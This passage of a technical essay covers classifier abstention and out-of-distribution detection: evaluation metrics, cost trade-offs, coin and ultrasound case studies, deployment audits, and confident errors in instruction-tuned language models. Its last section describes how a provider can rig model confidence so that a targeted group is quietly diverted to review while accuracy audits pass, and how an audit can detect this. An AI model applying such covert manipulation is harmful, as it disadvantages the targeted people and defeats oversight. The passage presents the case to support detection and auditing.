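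The system also returns sets of labels based on the class probabilities. At an α of 20%, it gave no label to 40% of the rare spectra. Sasli and colleagues interpret this as a strong sign that those spectra belong to no known class, but the argument in *Cautious Deep Learning* suggests that the evidence is weaker. A set of this kind is empty when no class is probable enough, which also happens when a known spectrum is ambiguous.

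Another refinement sets a separate confidence limit for each combination of predicted class and fifth of the anomaly scores. With one limit per class, about 18% of known spectra in the most anomalous fifth failed the confidence test, although the target was 5%. The separate limits brought the failure rate to about 5% in every fifth. This evens out false alarms by relaxing the confidence limit for the most anomalous spectra. Unknown spectra in that group will also pass more easily, so the anomaly threshold is still necessary.

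The losses from wrong labels and from abstaining can guide the choice of the anomaly threshold, much as they do in Chow's rule. Sasli and colleagues raised detection from 82.4% to 84.4% by flagging a spectrum if any of three separately trained versions flagged it, but false alarms rose from 1% to about 3%. If a wrong label is 20 times as bad as abstaining, each additional unknown spectrum detected reduces the loss by 19 units and each additional false alarm adds 1. The change then reduces the total loss only if more than about 5% of incoming spectra are unknown. If the designer cannot estimate this share, the practical choice is to set the threshold by how many false alarms people have time to check.

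## Evaluating abstention in deployment

The AUROC does not depend on how common OOD inputs are, but a detector's usefulness does. Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 inputs are OOD, and that a detector catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Its AUROC is about 0.98 if known and OOD scores follow normal distributions with equal spread. The detector flags 900 OOD inputs and accepts the other 100, but it also flags 49,950 known inputs. Only 1.8% of its flags are correct, so a person who checks them sees about 55 false alarms for every OOD input.

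The table applies the same detector to a million inputs with different shares of OOD inputs.

| OOD inputs | OOD inputs flagged | Known inputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 450,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |

The first row corresponds to a test set with equal numbers of known and OOD inputs. In the last row, for half of the flags to be correct while the detector still caught 90% of OOD inputs, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, which would require an AUROC of about 0.999. If the original detector's threshold were instead raised until half of its flags were correct, it would catch only about 31% of OOD inputs.

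### The cost of the whole system

The classifier also mislabels known inputs, and a detector may or may not help with those mistakes. A designer can compare systems by adding up the costs:

total cost = C_e × (wrong labels for known inputs) + C_o × (OOD inputs accepted) + C_r × (abstentions)

In Chow's rule, C_e is the cost of an error and C_r is the cost of an abstention. C_o is the cost of giving an OOD input a label. An abstention is needless if the classifier would have been right, but a person still has to handle the input.

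Suppose that the classifier in the example mislabels 3% of known inputs, and that any wrong label is as bad as 20 abstentions. The OOD detector is equally likely to reject a known input whether the classifier labels it correctly or not. A hypothetical confidence threshold also rejects 5% of known inputs, including 40% of those the classifier mislabels, but it rejects only half of the OOD inputs.

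| Rule | Wrong labels for known inputs | OOD inputs accepted | Abstentions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | 29,970 | 1,000 | 0 | 619,000 |
| OOD detector | 28,472 | 100 | 50,850 | 622,000 |
| Confidence threshold | 17,982 | 500 | 50,450 | 420,000 |

The OOD detector catches 90% of OOD inputs but has a slightly higher total loss than never abstaining, because about 48,500 of its abstentions are needless. The confidence threshold accepts five times as many OOD inputs but lowers the total loss by about a third. If accepting an OOD input is more than about 525 times as bad as abstaining, as it might be when the unknown class is a dangerous disease, the OOD detector has the lower total loss of the two. A system with separate thresholds for confidence and anomaly, like ASTRANet, could reduce both kinds of error, but each threshold adds abstentions.

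### Risk-coverage curves

Most OOD tests measure only how well a score separates two collections of inputs. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object that this does not match the usual purpose of catching the classifier's mistakes. If a detector rejects an in-distribution image that the classifier would have mislabelled, an OOD test counts this as a false alarm. They recommend using risk-coverage curves to test all abstention scores, including those from OOD research.

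To draw such a curve, a tester ranks the test inputs from most to least trusted, then calculates the selective risk when the classifier answers only the first input, the first two, and so on up to all of them. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) describes the curve as a common way to assess classifiers that abstain. A designer with a fixed threshold needs only one point on it. Researchers who compare methods usually want a single number that covers all thresholds. Jaeger and colleagues recommended the area under the curve (AURC), the average selective risk over all levels of coverage.

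*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) showed that the AURC can give the worse system the better score, because it puts very high weight on mistakes near the top of the confidence ranking. The table shows two invented systems that each rank 20 predictions. The AUROC for mistakes is the probability that a randomly chosen mistake has lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct answer.

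| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of mistakes | 3 | 4 |
| Positions of the mistakes | 1, 19, 20 | 10, 11, 12, 13 |
| AUROC for mistakes (higher is better) | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.188 | 0.125 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.058 | 0.095 |

System 1 makes fewer mistakes and ranks them better, but System 2 has the better (lower) AURC. System 1 is wrong on the input it trusts most, so its selective risk is 100% when it answers only that input, 50% when it answers two, and 33% when it answers three. This one mistake accounts for almost all of its AURC.

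Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalised risk, which divides the number of accepted mistakes by all the inputs instead of only the accepted ones. One accepted mistake out of 20 inputs then counts as 5% at any coverage. The area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) is the average of this risk over all levels of coverage. With many test inputs and accuracy a, it equals

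AUGRC = (1 − AUROC for mistakes) × a × (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

For a classifier with 90% accuracy and an AUROC for mistakes of 0.8, the AUGRC is 0.023. This means that, averaged over all thresholds, 2.3% of inputs get a wrong label that the system does not catch. A classifier with 95% accuracy does better, with an AUGRC of 0.016, even though its AUROC for mistakes is only 0.7. A designer can reduce undetected mistakes by improving either the classifier or the abstention score.

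When Traub and colleagues compared 13 abstention scores on six data sets, replacing the AURC with the AUGRC changed the three best scores on five of them. On CIFAR-10, the AURC was more favourable to one method than to another that was more accurate and ranked its predictions better. This happened because the better method had ranked a few of its 446 mistakes near the top. The images in those few cases were ambiguous or mislabelled.

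The AUGRC still averages over thresholds that nobody would use, and Traub and colleagues suggest restricting it to the relevant range of coverage when that is known. If the test includes OOD inputs, the result also depends on their share, as does the value of a flag. At a fixed threshold, selective risk is still the right measure for someone who receives an answer and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong.

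### When better detection does not bring better abstention

Jaeger and colleagues compared a discriminative and a characterising score on vision transformers, a type of image network. The table shows the AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for networks trained on CIFAR-100. Lower values are better. In the third row, the networks learned broad groups such as trees, and the test included kinds of tree absent from training.

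| Test condition | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Usual test images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New kinds within known groups | 70.0 | 158 |
| Unknown classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| Unknown classes from TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

The softmax probability did better in the first three rows, where every image has a correct label, while the distance did better on two of the three collections of unknown classes. Across all their data sets and networks, Jaeger and colleagues found no published method that beat simple softmax scores over the whole range of conditions. Some of these differences might change if measured with the AUGRC, but the first three rows are what we would expect if the distance often rejects unusual images that the classifier labels correctly.

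They also found that rounding can make the softmax probability look worse than it is. At the usual 32-bit precision, many high probabilities round to exactly 1, which erases the ranking among the most confident answers. On CIFAR-10, calculating the softmax at 64-bit precision raised a vision transformer's AUROC for detecting mistakes from 0.859 to 0.949. If this isn't corrected, rounding can give a characterising score an apparent advantage over the softmax probability.

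*Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (Wong, Christensen and colleagues, 2025), a study of fetal ultrasound, separates detection from abstention more directly. Its main classifier identifies whether an image shows the abdomen, brain, femur or thorax. Wong and colleagues also trained networks on the same images to identify the scanner, the type of image or the mother's body mass index group. They trained 160 networks in total, five for each combination of the four tasks and eight ways of measuring uncertainty.

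Networks trained to identify the scanner were the best at detecting images from another site and from less advanced scanners in Africa, with almost every measure of uncertainty. Wong and colleagues then used the uncertainty scores to decide which of these images the main classifier should skip, and measured its accuracy on the rest at every level of coverage. For this purpose, scores from networks trained on the anatomical task were generally better. The texture of an image reveals that it came from a different scanner, but the main classifier may still recognise the brain in it.

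The abstention test covered only the four known views. A separate detection test used images of other anatomical views, for which any label would have been wrong, so detecting these images was equivalent to abstaining usefully. Networks trained on the anatomical task were by far the best at detecting them when the images came from the same source as the training data, and slightly worse than the scanner networks when they came from the other site. OOD detection and useful abstention therefore conflict mainly when known classes change in appearance. Wong and colleagues recommend choosing a score by its OOD detection if it is meant to warn that the incoming data have changed, and by its abstention performance if it is meant to refer uncertain cases to a clinician.

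Abstention can also fail on inputs that look ordinary. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked language models 22,267 factual questions and counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers to which the model gave an average word probability of at least 0.95. They compared five models before and after the additional training that makes a model follow instructions. Confident errors rose in all five models, becoming 10 to 35 times as common. The exact increase is uncertain, since the count for one model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 50 to 1,768 in the main comparison but from 92 to 924 in another experiment on the same number of questions.

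They then tried to remove the confident errors of one instruction-trained model, LLaMA-3-8B, on 4,422 questions:

| Method | Confident errors left | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 324 | 100% |
| Threshold on entropy | 308 | 97.0% |
| Ten samples and a vote | 302 | 97.4% |
| Comparing the network's layers | 297 | 97.1% |
| Asking the model to express doubt | 306 | 65.2% |

An entropy threshold removed only 16 of the 324 confident errors. Voting did little better, partly because instruction-trained models often repeat the same mistake. Repeated sampling produced the same false answer for 68% of the confident errors.

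A detector of unusual inputs would be unlikely to flag these questions, because their form is ordinary. The questions are only partly familiar, however, since confident errors were most common for subjects with few Wikipedia page views, which probably appeared rarely in the models' training data. The models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Even so, a site that tests its system only with OOD inputs could miss this kind of error completely.

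### Coins from a working sorter

The coin-recognition competition of 2006 was an early test of a whole system on inputs from real use. After the euro replaced twelve European currencies, charities collected large numbers of old coins, which had to go back to the right national banks. Hanbury and Nölle, who organised the competition, used images from an automatic sorting process at the Austrian Research Centers, with coin types that people had checked by hand. The training data covered 692 classes. The test set contained 10,000 coins, of which 242 belonged to no training class. The national banks wanted at most one coin in 10,000 misclassified, so a wrong label was much worse than an abstention.

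The winning program classified 9,724 coins correctly, labelled none wrongly and called the others unknown, so it must have rejected all 242 unknown coins. *An Efficient Gradient based Registration Technique for Coin Recognition*, by the program's developers Reisert, Ronneberger and Burkhardt, counts rejected unknown coins as correct in its own tests. If the competition did the same, the program needlessly rejected 276 of the 9,758 known coins, or 2.8%.

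If n random checks find no errors, the true error rate may still be above zero. Its 95% upper bound is about 3/n, because at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of finding no errors. The bound is 0.03% for the 10,000 coins, three times the rate the banks allowed, and 1.2% for the 242 unknown coins.

The program compares each side of a coin with average images of the known coins of similar size, and rejects the coin if the two sides match different classes. It then checks the coin's thickness, radius and the angle between its two sides. These checks resemble Davidsson's ranges, but Reisert and colleagues found that agreement between the two sides was by far the most effective test. An unknown coin passes this test only if both sides happen to look most like the same known coin. In one test with 10,000 coins, adding the other checks and some special rules for similar coins reduced the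 wrong labels from six to two and the correct results from 9,764 to 9,727. The benchmark gave one point for a correct result and deducted 100 for a wrong one, so these additions raised the score. Across 30,000 coins, the program accepted seven labelled "unknown", six of which closely resembled known coins or had been mislabelled.

Van der Maaten and Boon's program, *COIN-O-MATIC*, allows a more direct comparison. It classifies each side of a coin by its three most similar training images. If the two sides disagree, the program combines their 15 nearest matches to choose a class, then checks the coin against the average image of that class. Van der Maaten and Boon tested the program with and without this check on 5,000 coins, 3% to 4% of which were unknown.

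| | Correct | Wrong | Called unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the check | 78.0% | 16.8% | 5.2% |
| With the check | 72.1% | 1.9% | 27.0% |

(The published figures in the last row add up to 101%.) The check removed about 745 wrong labels and lost about 295 correct ones. With a penalty of 100 points for each wrong label, this raises the score from about −80,100 to −5,900. Rejecting every coin would score zero, so the program would still have done worse than that without the benchmark's bonus of 25 points for every class it recognised at least once. The benchmark also excluded programs that classified fewer than 70% of coins correctly.

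This comparison of the same classifier with and without a characterising step clearly favours adding one. But van der Maaten and Boon did not test the obvious alternative of rejecting every coin whose sides are classified differently, as the winning program does. They also did not compare the characterising step with a confidence threshold at the same coverage. The coin and ultrasound studies used stored images, and none of them ran a discriminative and a characterising detector side by side on live inputs while people acted on the results.

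### Putting a detector into use

Stored test data cannot show how many OOD inputs a particular site receives. A cautious way to find out is to run the system silently first, recording its label and score for every live input while people make all the decisions without seeing its output. Their decisions then serve as the correct labels.

A silent run can measure the false-alarm rate quickly, but measuring the detection rate takes much longer. With 1,000 known inputs, a measured false-alarm rate of 5% is accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points. If one input in 1,000 is OOD, collecting 30 OOD inputs takes about 30,000 inputs, and if the detector catches 27 of the 30, its true detection rate could be anywhere between 74% and 98%. The site can speed this up by adding its own OOD examples, such as foreign coins, but these cover only the kinds of input that someone thought of.

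The silent run also provides local data for setting the threshold. Suppose the developer set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the site's camera raises the anomaly scores of all known inputs by half a standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, the false-alarm rate rises to 12.6%. Setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of local known inputs brings the rate back to 5% but does not improve the classifier's accuracy. In the ultrasound study, accuracy fell at the second site, and further with the less advanced scanners. A site that only adjusts its threshold could suppress justified warnings, so it has to check the labels at the same time.

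Once the system answers on its own, nobody sees the OOD inputs it accepts unless people audit a random sample of accepted inputs. If they check 3,000 and find no OOD input, the 95% upper bound on the share of accepted inputs that are OOD is about 0.1%. In the opening example, the system accepts 949,150 inputs, so up to about 950 of them could be OOD at that bound. The audit therefore barely rules out a detector that misses all 1,000 OOD inputs.

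The true share in that example is 100 in 949,150, or about 0.011%. An audit of 3,000 accepted inputs would find no OOD input about 73% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, people would need to check about 28,500. If none of those were OOD, the upper bound would fall to about the true share. Audits are much better at measuring ordinary mistakes. If 3% of the accepted inputs have a wrong label, a sample of 3,000 contains about 90 mistakes, enough to estimate the error rate to within about 0.6 percentage points.

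Overall rates can hide large differences between groups. If 90% of inputs come from a group with a false-alarm rate of 3% and the rest from a group with a rate of 23%, the overall rate is still 5%, but people in the smaller group would wait for a human decision almost eight times as often. Emde's soybean example suggests that this is a particular risk for characterising classifiers when the training data contain few examples of a group. The site should compare coverage and selective risk between groups as well as between classes. If it audits each group separately, n in the 3/n bound is the number of checks in that group.

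After deployment, the share of inputs that the detector flags is a poor guide to the number of OOD inputs, although it is easy to monitor. At 10,000 inputs a day, the detector in the example flags about 509. If OOD inputs became twice as common, it would flag about 517, but the daily count typically varies by about 22 by chance. A clear rise in flags is more likely to mean that known inputs have changed, for instance because a lens is dirty or a laboratory has replaced its scanner.

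After such a change, the site needs new labelled examples to reset the threshold and recalibrate the class probabilities. This may not be enough, because calibration alone cannot correct a bad ranking, as *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) explains. If a new scanner makes the classifier more confident about its mistakes than about its correct answers, lowering all the probabilities by the same rule still ranks the mistakes above the correct answers. The designer then has to change the score, or retrain the classifier or its class descriptions.

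### Abstention as a way to refuse people

A provider can also deliberately misuse abstention. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender alters its model to report low confidence for this group, so the system sends their applications to a slow and demanding review. An accuracy audit does not detect the change because the model still predicts the right outcome for these applicants.

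Rabanser and colleagues demonstrated this on loan data. They reduced the model's confidence for people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a loan for home improvements, about 2% of the data. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 91.7% to 91.8%. In a second test, on photographs of faces, they reduced confidence only for white men, and accuracy again stayed almost the same.

This manipulation affects calibration, because the model is right far more often than its confidence suggests. In the loan test, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, and it was 11 points in the confidence range where the targeted applicants fell. The proposed audit measures this gap on labelled examples. The provider could invent the confidence values it reports, so the audit also requires a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that the values came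 from the provider's model without revealing the model.

The proof took 0.4 seconds per example for the loan model but about 333 seconds for the face network, so an audit with 1,000 photographs would take almost four days. The audit works only if its examples include enough people from the targeted group. The manipulation was harder to detect when the examples included fewer of these people or when the reduction in confidence was small. Models are often badly calibrated by accident, so a failed audit does not prove bad intent, and Rabanser and colleagues treat it as a reason to investigate further.

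The method measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, so it suits classifiers that abstain when the highest class probability is low. It does not work for classifiers that abstain based on distance to a class mean, because that distance does not estimate how often the classifier is right. A provider could narrow the description of a class until it excluded an unwanted group, and the class probabilities would stay perfectly calibrated. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare abstention rates between groups and find out how often the classifier would have been right about the people it abstained on.
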